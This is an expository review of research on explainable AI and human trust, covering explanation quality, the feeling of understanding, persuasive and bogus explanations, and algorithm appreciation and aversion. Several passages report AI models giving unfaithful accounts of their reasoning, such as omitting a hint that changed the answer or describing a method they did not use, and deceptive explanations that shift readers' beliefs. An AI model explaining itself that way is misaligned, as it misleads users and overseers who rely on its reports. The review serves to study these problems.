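People could still misjudge when to trust AI systems even if XAI researchers followed Miller's advice and produced explanations that people found clear and relevant. An explanation can answer the right question, at the right length and in plain words, even when the system's output is wrong. Of Grice's four maxims, only quality concerns truth, and a listener usually cannot tell from the explanation itself whether the speaker has followed that maxim.

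Two experiments described earlier support this. The contrasts that Buçinca and colleagues tested helped people learn but did not help them reject wrong suggestions. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiment adopted persuasive false answers about as often as true ones.

People may trust AI outputs partly because making sense of a claim makes it seem more likely. Preston and Epley gave participants a claim that psychologists generally accept but most people have not heard of. Some participants listed observations that the claim could explain, and others listed observations that could explain the claim. Both groups then gave the claim a higher probability than people who had done neither task, although they had received no new evidence. These participants came up with the connections themselves, so an explanation from a machine might have a weaker effect.

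Besides sharing knowledge, people explain things to persuade others, assign blame and manage impressions, according to Miller's survey. A justification, for example, shows why a decision was good but not necessarily how anyone reached it. Antaki and Leudar found that most statements in explanations back up a claim. "The water is hot because the heating is on" explains the temperature to someone who has felt the water, but it is an argument that the water is hot to someone who doubts it. Likewise, a user who already accepts an AI's answer and one who doubts it could read the same text for different purposes.

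Grice's maxims describe cooperative conversation, but the two sides of an explanation may want different things. A refused applicant wants to know what decided the case, while the bank may want to avoid a complaint and protect its reputation. An explanation that serves the bank can be polite, relevant and brief, and still omit the main cause. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the techniques they use to reconcile a person's beliefs with a system's model can also be used to lie. In the delivery robot example, a program that searches for whatever would make the route seem sensible could report a closed corridor when every corridor is open.

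Miller expects users to realise that XAI is meant to gain their trust, and to discount its explanations as a result. He cites an experiment by Dodd and Bradshaw in which participants read an account of a car accident from either a driver involved or a bystander. Participants later remembered false assumptions in the bystander's account as facts, but not those in the driver's. People who see an AI as a neutral bystander may therefore be less careful than people who think it speaks for a company.

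A defender of Miller's argument can reply that people cannot judge a system by an explanation they do not understand. To be understood, explanations usually need to resemble the ones people give each other, but not always. Engineers learn a great deal from charts that follow few conversational rules, and the users in Kulesza's study of song recommendations learned most from explanations that took more effort. The resemblance matters more for people with little time or training, who make up most of the users Miller has in mind. Their trust can be warranted only if the explanation is also faithful, or if they have some other way to detect errors.

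### Explanation by chatbot

When Miller wrote his survey, few systems could hold a conversation about their decisions. Language models now meet several of his social conditions. They can answer follow-up questions, refer to earlier parts of a conversation and rephrase an answer for a beginner, but a system with these abilities may not use them well. In another of Mathur and Desai's scenarios, a 72-year-old woman asks a health app why it flagged a problem, and it replies with blood pressure averages and a "medication adherence score". The figures are accurate, but she does not understand them and does not mention the problem to her doctor.

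In their third scenario, a travel assistant recommends parks to a man named David and explains that he had mentioned travelling with a child. The answer is clear, relevant and based on the conversation, but David cannot tell whether his remark influenced the recommendation or the assistant cited it afterwards to make the recommendation sound reasonable. Language models are thus good at following the maxims of relation and manner but can easily break the maxim of quality. The risk is smaller when a chatbot explains a separate model and can query it, because it can then report what that model calculated.

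*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 30 health professionals which found that conversation helped them understand a model's assessments. It also cites a review that found few comparisons between conversational explanations and other kinds. Without such a comparison, any benefit might come from simply having an explanation rather than from being able to discuss it.

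In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people with experience in business decisions to predict hourly bike rentals with the help of a model. The researchers had trained the model on too little data, so it made noticeable mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Everyone saw charts of how each feature affected the prediction. One group could also question a chatbot with access to the model, and the other got a fixed set of questions and answers.

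Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and learned the correct number after each one. They then made new predictions without feedback or assistance and answered questions about how the model worked and where it went wrong. This resembles Walton's examination because participants had to apply what they had learned.

| Measure | Participants | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
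| Average prediction error | 99 bikes | 121 bikes (model alone) |
| Questions on how the model works | about 48% correct | 20% (guessing) |
| Questions on where it goes wrong | about 33% correct | 17% (guessing) |

The group with the chatbot did no better than the other group on any of the three measures. But with only 42 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, and neither group used the assistance much. The better predictions do not show that the explanations helped, because everyone received charts and feedback, and participants could doubt from common sense alone that people cycle more in strong winds. The researchers had also told participants that the model was imperfect, a warning that people who use a chatbot may not receive or may ignore.

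Kruschel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which conversational systems gave people faster answers, better understanding and more trust than fixed displays. They also cite He and colleagues, who found that people relied too much on such systems and suggest that a language model's fluency may make people feel they understand a system better than they do.

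## Understanding and the feeling of understanding

To tell whether people understand a system or only feel that they do, researchers need a definition of understanding that does not rely on self-report. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) use a definition from earlier work, in which a person understands a model if they can see which attributes cause its outputs and can predict how a change in the situation would change those outputs. Someone who understands a loan model in this sense can roughly predict the risk it will assign to a new application. They should also have some idea of where the model goes wrong, which Kruschel and colleagues asked about in their bike-rental experiment.

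The feeling of understanding is the experience of something making sense. It often accompanies real understanding, but people can have it for reasons unrelated to anything they have learned. Brown University (2016) reported an experiment in which 257 volunteers read brief descriptions of phenomena and rated how well they understood them. Their ratings averaged 2.10 when they read that scientists understood the phenomenon and 1.90 otherwise, even though the researchers had reminded them that a description is not an explanation. The difference is small, but nothing in the descriptions justified it. People who assume that engineers understand an AI system might likewise feel that they understand it themselves.

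### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil showed that people believe they understand how things work better than they do, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower than at first.

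People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures, and Chromik and colleagues review several possible reasons. People can quickly check whether they know a country's capital by trying to name it. Knowledge of a mechanism is harder to check because the parts have parts of their own, so it is unclear what a complete explanation would include. A person who can name the pedals, chain and gears of a bicycle may also mistake this for knowing how they work together. And because people rarely practice explaining mechanisms, they seldom discover the gaps in their knowledge.

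Another possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker. They want to know which buttons to press, and an account of short-range radio waves would not help. An experienced chatbot user may likewise know which requests get good results and mistake this for knowledge of how the chatbot produces them. That practical knowledge may help the user predict some failures, but it does not explain why the chatbot gave a particular answer.

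Finding a specific gap may not be the only reason ratings drop. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that trying to explain one phenomenon also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated ones. Someone who struggles to explain a zipper may therefore become less confident that they understand earthquakes. Similarly, a lower rating after a difficult test about an AI system shows that the person's earlier confidence was fragile, but not exactly which part of the system they had misunderstood.

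### Testing the illusion on feature explanations

Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of an AI's outputs create the same illusion. They used SHAP, a popular method for generating feature-importance explanations. SHAP starts from a baseline prediction and divides the difference between the baseline and the actual prediction among the features:

predicted risk = baseline + sum of the features' contributions

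In the loan data, the baseline risk of default was 32%. One applicant had three or more dependents, and this lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

The contributions are based on Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. A feature's contribution is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. An invented loan model with two features shows what this averaging can hide. The model gives a 10% risk to an applicant with neither a missed payment nor a large loan, 20% to an applicant with either one, and 60% to an applicant with both. For simplicity, the baseline is the applicant with neither.

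For an applicant with both a missed payment and a large loan, the missed payment adds 10 points if it is counted first (from 10% to 20%) and 40 points if it is counted second (from 20% to 60%). Its contribution is the average, 25 points. The large loan also contributes 25 points, and 10 + 25 + 25 gives the correct total of 60%. But someone who remembers that "a missed payment adds 25 points" would predict 35% for the next applicant, who has a missed payment and a small loan, while the model would give 20%. The mistake comes from applying an accurate explanation of one case to all cases.

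The participants played private lenders on an imaginary loan website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk and coloured cells showing how much each feature had raised or lowered that risk. They could sort the table, load more requests and invent applicants to see what the model would predict. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and used only seven features.

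Forty people took part with a moderator present, and 107 took part online without one. Most had little practical knowledge of AI. They rated their understanding on a seven-point scale, on which 4 meant that they understood the relative importance of the features and 7 meant that they also understood how the features interact. These were the average ratings:

| After this stage | With moderator (40) | Online (107) |
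|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the model's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing how many predictions were right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online group's ratings, but the test results then lowered them below where they had started. In the moderated group, 63% of participants finished with a lower rating than they had given after exploring the explanations, as did 72% of the online group. They had reason to lower their ratings, because out of eight questions about what the model would predict, the moderated group answered an average of 2.85 correctly and the online group 2.66, while guessing would have produced 1.86.

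The moderated group's ratings fell significantly after they wrote an explanation, as in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments. The online group spent less time on every task, and their ratings fell significantly only when they saw their scores. Anyone who learns that they got about three questions out of eight right is likely to rate their understanding lower, so the online result is weaker evidence of the original illusion. It does show that people could write about the model and try to predict its outputs without noticing how little they knew. Everyone saw explanations before taking the test, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations improved people's understanding as well as their confidence.

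Expertise may not remove the problem. Chromik and colleagues cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the charts from explanation tools at face value and failed to use them to find faults in the data or the model.

### Clarity as a signal to stop thinking

Most people who use AI advice never take a test like this one, so they need another way to judge when they have thought about an answer enough. In *The Seductions of Clarity*, Nguyen (2021) argues that people often rely on the feeling of clarity. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people tend to continue while they are confused and move on once the matter seems clear. This shortcut only works if clarity is easier to obtain than full understanding, so people will sometimes have one without the other. Anyone who can make other people feel that clarity can therefore get them to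 stop before they find the flaws.

Nguyen works out how someone might fake clarity by first describing real understanding. People who understand a subject see how facts connect, and can use those connections to explain new cases and make predictions. They feel the facts fit together, and then feel a sense of ease and power. A manipulator would therefore offer simple categories and a ready explanation for every event, as conspiracy theories do. Manipulators also have an advantage over honest explainers, who must include awkward facts even when these make the account harder to follow.

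Clarity can mislead people without anyone intending it. Nguyen's other main example is institutions' use of numbers, such as the Human Development Index, which reduces a country's quality of life to one score. Administrators may have good reasons for creating such scores, but a single number can make a subject seem more settled than it is. A feature contribution of "−7 points" could have the same effect on a loan applicant. XAI researchers who choose between explanations by asking users which they find clearest may also favor those that make users feel they understand, whether or not they do.

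Nguyen supports his argument with research on fluency, the ease with which people process information. People are more likely to believe a statement if it is familiar or printed in a legible font. He cites an analysis by Reber and Unkelbach, which found that fluency is a useful guide to truth when most of the statements people meet are true, and that it becomes more useful as the share of true statements grows. The same reasoning might justify a person in accepting a fluent answer from a chatbot that is usually right. But fluency would not help them pick out the wrong answers, because a language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong.

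Another philosopher, J.D. Trout, thinks scientists should largely ignore the feeling of understanding and judge explanations by how well they predict. Nguyen replies that this suits long scientific projects but not everyday decisions, which people have little time to make. People who use AI systems can sometimes do a quick version of Trout's test. A lender could guess the model's next risk score before looking at it, and a few bad guesses would show that they had learned less from the explanations than they thought.

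Nguyen expects people to correct a misleading shortcut more easily when its failures are obvious, as when a badly designed bridge falls down. He worries more about morality and complex social questions, where errors are hard to see. But people do not always change course even when they can see the errors. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, most of the students followed their advisor again after learning that it had misled them four times.

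Nguyen calls his view a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. The fluency experiments show that ease increases belief, but not that people stop investigating because something feels clear. They might stop because checking takes effort or they don't know how to do it. Nie (2024), in *The dark side of clarity*, makes the stronger claim that the experience of clarity can in certain cases compel belief. If so, telling people to be suspicious of clear explanations might not help much.

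### Reasons that contain no information

If the feeling of having a reason can influence people by itself, an empty reason should sometimes work as well as a real one. In 1978 the psychologists Langer, Blank and Chanowitz tested this at a university photocopier. An experimenter asked 120 people about to use the machine whether she or he could go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and others an empty one ("because I have to make copies").

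| Favour | Request only | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% agreed | 93% agreed | 94% agreed |
| Large | 24% agreed | 24% agreed | 42% agreed |

The empty reason worked only when the favour was small. When the favour would take more time, people apparently paid attention to the content of the reason. The groups were small, with about 15 people in each group asked for a small favour, so the percentages are uncertain. If the result applies to AI, empty explanations should most influence decisions that people consider unimportant.

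Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to intelligent systems in 2019. They used the term "placebic explanations" for justifications that convey no information. An example would be "We recommend this because our algorithm selected it for you." According to *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), they found that such explanations can affect trust about as much as real ones.

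Spillner and colleagues measured behaviour as well as trust, using explanations that were detailed but false. Their 80 participants each judged whether ten old entries in the Eurovision Song Contest had come first or last. They saw the lyrics and could hear 20 seconds of the music. They then saw an AI's predictions and could change their answers. Half the participants also saw a "bogus explanation" for each prediction. For each one, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it to write an explanation. The researchers had also made up the predictions, so that exactly half were right.

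The bogus explanations did not make people follow the AI more. When the AI disagreed with them, participants in both groups switched to its answer only about 8% of the time. Ten people without explanations and seven with them switched at least once. On a trust questionnaire scored from −2 to 2, the median was −0.22 with explanations and −0.55 without, but only 31 people completed it. The differences between the groups in switching and in how people saw the AI were not statistically significant. Because participants had already committed to an answer and rarely changed it, the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect on behaviour.

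In the comments, 23 people said how plausible they found the explanations. Ten called them plausible to some degree, and another six found them plausible but had reservations, mostly that the AI had too little information. Only two called them implausible. Some explanations included praise for the singer's delivery or the tempo, but nobody pointed out that this conflicted with what participants had read, which was that the AI used only the artist, country and lyrics. One person noticed that the explanations contradicted one another, which a reader can discover only by comparing several cases.

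People can also see a pattern where none exists. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. A gauge called the E-meter moved as they typed, and a caption described it as the output of an algorithm that assessed how positive or negative their writing was. In fact, the gauge moved at random after each word of more than four letters. Because it ignored short words such as "the", it seemed to respond to meaning.

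Nearly twice as many people rated the E-meter accurate as inaccurate, and the median rating was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". But the study had only 12 participants, four of whom had helped the researchers improve the design as they went along, so the ratio depends on a handful of people. Springer and colleagues call the work a small pilot. A gauge that drifts at random will also match some people's moods by chance, and those people had some reason to call it accurate.

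Participants' written comments give a better idea of how they came to trust the algorithm. Several tested the gauge by typing emotional words. One saw it rise after "father" and "trust" and concluded that the algorithm associated these words with good things. Another excused a poor result with "I did not give it enough to work with". Three wrote as if the algorithm could detect feelings they had left out of the text. The researchers attribute this partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. Participants had read that the algorithm was intelligent and looked for signs that it was. The belief that machines are accurate because they are machines may also have contributed to their trust.

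### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

A bogus explanation can be plausible without being faithful to what the model did. Spillner and colleagues take this distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg, who define plausibility as how reasonable an explanation sounds to people. Readers can judge plausibility from the text, but they need evidence about the model to judge faithfulness.

The order in which a language model writes can provide some of that evidence. The model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece can influence only what follows. If the answer comes before the reasons, the written reasons cannot have helped produce it. They might still describe the processing that did, but this isn't guaranteed. Many current models write their reasoning before they answer, which makes it possible for the reasoning to affect the answer.

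To test whether such reasoning is complete, Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the remaining cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer with no sign that the hint had changed the model's answer.

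Both models are old, and newer ones may do better or worse. The test also shows only whether the reasoning omits one known cause. Other steps in the reasoning may have contributed to the answer, and on difficult problems a model may need to write out its working. But someone who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer would most want to know about a cause like the hint, because it had nothing to do with the question.

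In 2025, other Anthropic researchers took a different approach and examined the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, as it added 36 and 59. Some parts of the model estimated the rough size of the sum while others worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the one. The answer and the arithmetic in the explanation were both correct, but the model had not used that method, so a reader would have come away with a false belief about how the model found the answer.

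### Length, confidence and persuasion

Since readers can't see whether reasons are faithful, they may judge an answer by how it looks. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), compared how confident language models were in their answers with how confident people were in them after reading the models' explanations. People overestimated how accurate the answers were, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy better. This suggests that readers do use information in the text, but that the usual wording gave them too little information about the model's confidence.

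People may also infer confidence from the speed and apparent ease of an answer. In an experiment by the psychologists Colombatto and Fleming, participants watched people or AI systems make decisions and estimated how confident each one was. According to HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, they rated a person or system as more confident when it answered quickly or seemed to find the question easy, even when this was not justified. Speed is a reasonable sign of confidence in people, who tend to hesitate when unsure, but a chatbot's speed may depend mostly on the hardware and the length of the answer.

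If better-sounding reasons make people more confident, they might also change people's decisions. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) with 320 people recruited online. Half predicted whether students had passed a course, and the others predicted whether people earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about each case and a prediction from GPT-4o, a language model that was right roughly 70% of the time. One group in each half saw no explanation. The others saw an explanation written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the correct answer after each one.

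The researchers asked GPT-4o to give its prediction before its explanation. When they asked for a different style, the prediction stayed the same in 56 of 58 income cases and 55 of 58 student cases. The strength of the language therefore depended mainly on the instructions and gave readers little information about whether the prediction was right.

The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44). They affected how often people followed the AI, but the differences between conditions accounted for only about 3% of the variation. People followed it significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The somewhat persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect, and the extremely persuasive ones did not significantly increase reliance. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase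 reliance and reduce accuracy, but the results supported neither prediction. Participants may have found the most persuasive explanations unconvincing because their language was exaggerated and manipulative.

Further analysis suggested why people relied on the AI more without becoming more accurate. People in every condition followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. Those who saw explanations followed both kinds more often than those who did not, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. About 30% of participants who saw only the prediction or a neutral explanation did better than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw persuasive explanations. That difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, so the findings are better treated as hypotheses to test in another experiment.

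Written reasons can also improve real understanding. Marusich and colleagues cite work by Martens and colleagues, who used a language model to turn SHAP values into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the raw values in 93% of cases, and they answered questions about the model's reasoning much better. The stories did not change how often users' own decisions agreed with the model's. The feeling of understanding and real understanding increased together, probably because the language model was putting calculated contributions into words and did not have to invent a cause.

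An explainer who wants to mislead has more freedom than an honest one. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 589 people true and false news headlines with an AI's verdict on each and, in some conditions, an explanation. Some explanations were honest, and others argued for the wrong verdict. The deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than the honest ones did. They also increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than a wrong verdict with no explanation. This is the advantage that Nguyen attributes to manipulators. But when an explanation's logic was invalid, people found it less credible and the deception had less effect. Readers can check an argument's logic without knowing anything about the model, though a valid argument can still start from a false premise.

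Reasons can also increase compliance when nobody intends to deceive. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 proposals for new products and services. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to accept or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. Those with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, and the AI's influence was strongest when it recommended rejection.

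The researchers compared the evaluators' choices with in-depth assessments by experts. Both groups with AI help chose better than the people who worked alone. Written reasons made evaluators follow the AI more often but did not improve their choices further, and may have led them to reject more promising proposals. The evaluators had to work quickly, which is when Nguyen would expect a clear reason to make people stop thinking. Alternatively, a specific criticism of a proposal may be harder to dismiss than a bare "reject", especially for someone with no time to look for the proposal's strengths.

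## Why machine advice seems objective

People also follow machine advice that comes without reasons, as some evaluators in Lane and colleagues' experiment did. One possible cause is perceived objectivity, the belief that an output is free of personal bias, opinion and interest. A loan applicant may suspect a bank employee of disliking them or wanting to meet a sales target, but is less likely to suspect a computer of either. Some users call a chatbot objective even when it flatters them.

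### Source, task and format

Advice can seem objective because of its source, its task or its format, and a computer's risk score for a loan seems objective in all three ways. It comes from a program with no opinions or interests of its own. It predicts whether the borrower will repay, which someone can later check. It is also a number, such as 37.2%, rather than a remark such as "seems unreliable".

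A program can seem objective and still be inaccurate. A thermometer with a faulty sensor has no opinions, but its readings are wrong. A program can also give a wrong answer to a question that has a right one. A lending program will report a borrower's risk to one decimal place whether it learned from a million loans or from fifty, so the decimal place is not evidence that the estimate is reliable.

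A bank's program for scoring loan applicants can be unfair even though it has no interests of its own. The bank does have interests, and its staff chose what the program should predict and which records it should learn from. If earlier employees refused good applicants from one neighbourhood, a program trained to imitate their decisions will refuse such applicants too. Checking the scores against repayments won't reveal the mistake, because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

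### Rules in place of judgement

The link between machines and objectivity is older than computers. In *Objectivity* (2007), the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison describe "mechanical objectivity", an ideal that spread among scientists in the nineteenth century. Scientists tried to follow a procedure, often with a camera or another instrument, so that their own judgement could not affect the result. Earlier illustrators had corrected a specimen's flaws to show what was typical of its kind. Under the new ideal, the picture kept the flaws, even if this made it less useful.

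In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Theodore Porter argues that public officials turn to fixed numerical rules mainly when outsiders distrust their judgement, because a rule makes a decision look less like a personal choice. An official who applies a formula is hard to accuse of favouritism, although someone had to choose the formula.

Many people think of algorithms as fixed rules. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) asked 226 people what an algorithm was, and 42% described an equation or calculation, while 26% described a step-by-step procedure. One person added that it should always give the same result for the same input. A simple loan formula does this, but a chatbot often gives different answers to the same question.

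### The machine heuristic

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves people from weighing all the evidence. In 2008 the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed that people use one he called the machine heuristic, which is to assume that anything a machine produces is accurate and unbiased. In his model, a cue such as a byline naming an algorithm brings the rule to mind, which then affects how credible the content seems.

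Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, traces the idea that machines seem objective to a 2001 experiment by Sundar and Nass, which only partly supported it. Readers thought news was of higher quality when a computer, rather than a human editor, had supposedly selected it, but they did not find it more credible or like it more.

Researchers often assumed that the machine heuristic was at work without measuring it, so Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed a questionnaire. They drew ideas for its items from 270 people's answers to open questions, tested the items on 448 others, and confirmed the results with another 411. The final scale has seven items. They also identified six groups of words that describe machines and contribute to the belief: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Only "fair"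 is close to objectivity. Someone could believe strongly in the machine heuristic mainly because they think machines are competent, rather than because they think machines are impartial.

People can also see machines as rigid and likely to miss nuances that a person would notice. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, call this belief the negative machine heuristic. They showed 291 adults in the United States either a human or an AI fact-checker that flagged misinformation. The fact-checker judged stories by the evidence, judged them by typical features of fake news, or did not reveal its method. The negative belief and its positive counterpart both predicted how much people trusted the fact-checker. People understood the evidence-based method better, but it was also more likely to make them think that an algorithm lacked the necessary judgement. Learning how a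 system works can therefore make people doubt that a machine should do the job.

The positive belief may affect what people tell machines as well as what they accept from them. Sundar and Kim's *Machine Heuristic* (2019) reports an experiment in which 160 people used a chat agent to find and buy a plane ticket, and the agent then asked for their credit card details. People were more willing to give these details to a machine agent than to a human one. The difference was much larger among those who believed more strongly that machines are secure and trustworthy, and people without this belief treated both agents alike.

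Participants in Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* only reported what they intended to do, so they might be more careful with a real credit card. Sundar suggested that people may trust machines because machines do not gossip or plan to misuse personal information. But a machine's operator might do either, so a chat agent on a fraudulent travel site is no safer than a dishonest clerk.

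### Measuring how much advice people take

The usual measure of how far advice changes someone's mind is weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. The weight is undefined if the first estimate already equals the advice.

Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. They then told everyone that the answer might be 163 pounds and let them guess again. Half read that this was the average estimate of people in an earlier experiment, and the others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the "algorithm" just averaged 415 earlier guesses.

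Participants guessing a man's weight moved an average of 45% of the way toward the advice when the researchers credited it to an algorithm, and 30% when they credited it to people. At these averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was then advised 163 would move up to 152 if the advice was credited to the algorithm, but only to 149 if it was credited to people. The man weighed 164 pounds, so following the advice more closely made participants more accurate.

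The researchers called this preference algorithm appreciation. They also found it when people predicted where songs would rank on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular US songs, and when people predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable a fictional person would find a possible date.

| Task | Participants | Weight when credited to an algorithm | Weight when credited to people |
|---|---|---|---|
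| A man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

These results surprised experts. Logg and colleagues showed the attraction task to 119 researchers, many of whom studied judgement and decision-making, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers expected advice from people to receive 0.14 more weight than advice from the algorithm.

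People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still use it too little. In another experiment, 671 participants received either one randomly chosen person's estimate or an algorithm's estimate based on those of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, they should have given the person's advice a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight close to 1. They gave the person's advice 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they fell further short of the ideal with the algorithm.

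### One's own opinion and expertise

People's preference for an algorithm's estimate weakens when the alternative is their own judgement. Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to choose whose estimate of the number of air passengers leaving a U.S. state would determine their bonus. The algorithm was chosen by 88% when the alternative was another participant and by 66% when it was themselves. Participants were more confident in their own estimates than in another participant's, and most confident in the algorithm's.

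Participants may have chosen the algorithm partly because it was described to them as "a sophisticated model, put together by thoughtful analysts". Choosing it over their own judgement was also sensible, so the 66% figure is not evidence of automation bias, the tendency to favour automated suggestions over contrary information, including one's own correct judgement.

Seventy people who worked in U.S. national security and 301 members of the public estimated a man's weight and the probability of three events, including whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by July 2017. The public relied more on advice from algorithms than on advice from people, but the professionals relied little on either. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's. This comparison rests on only three events, and the groups differed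 in more than expertise, since all but three of the professionals were men. Still, the professionals seem to have been reluctant to take advice from people as well as from machines.

### Difficult questions

People might rely on a machine more when they are less sure of their own answer. Bogert, Schecter and Watson tested this in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (2021), which reports three experiments with 1,500 people in total. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, then saw a number that supposedly came from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people.

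In the first experiment, each participant saw advice from only one of these sources, and the advice was always correct. Participants gave the algorithm's advice about 0.11 more weight, and difficult photographs increased this difference by another 0.04. In the second experiment, everyone saw advice from both sources. They again gave the algorithm more weight overall, but on easy photographs the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Earlier studies had found either that difficulty had no effect or that it made people rely on algorithms less, so the pattern may depend on the task.

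In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the true number. Participants gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, and the reduction was slightly larger for the algorithm (more than 0.14) than for the crowd (about 0.11), so they were not following the label blindly. Their preference for the algorithm may also have been reasonable, because a program trained on thousands of photographs might well count crowds better than people.

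### After the machine makes a mistake

Unlike these experiments, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) let some participants see how accurate the algorithm had been. In the first study, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school and predicted how successful past students had been. Some made 15 practice predictions and saw how far off they were. Others watched a statistical model make 15 predictions, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own or the model's next ten predictions would determine their bonus.

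In the practice round, the model's predictions were off by 23 percentile points on average, and the participants' by 27. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.0 among people who had seen no results and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

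Dietvorst and colleagues called people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes "algorithm aversion". They found it again when people ranked states by number of air passengers and when people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. In the ranking task, participants' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In three of the four studies that compared people who had seen the model's results with people who had not, the effect was significant even among those who saw the model outperform the human.

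The two lines of research conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that, before seeing any results, participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues either preferred the model or had no clear preference. People seem to start with high expectations of machines and lower them quickly when they see errors.

If people had chosen the model mainly because it was impartial, its errors should have mattered little, since they were no evidence that it had opinions or interests. People probably cared more about whether it was accurate.

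Mistakes lead to aversion only if people notice them, however. The participants in these studies saw the true result next to each prediction, but a person who asks a chatbot about a symptom or a legal problem may never learn whether the answer was right. Even clear feedback does not always lead to aversion, as the students who kept following Jones and colleagues' misleading advisor showed.

### Tasks that seem to need a human

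Whether people accept a machine's advice also depends on what they think the task requires. In earlier studies that Logg and colleagues review, people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's, and people who imagined being patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. But for logic problems, participants agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from a computer system rather than a person.

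In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks they considered subjective. When the researchers presented a task as more objective, people became more willing to trust an algorithm with it. This is good evidence that a task's perceived objectivity affects reliance, because the researchers changed how the task seemed while keeping the choice between algorithm and human the same.

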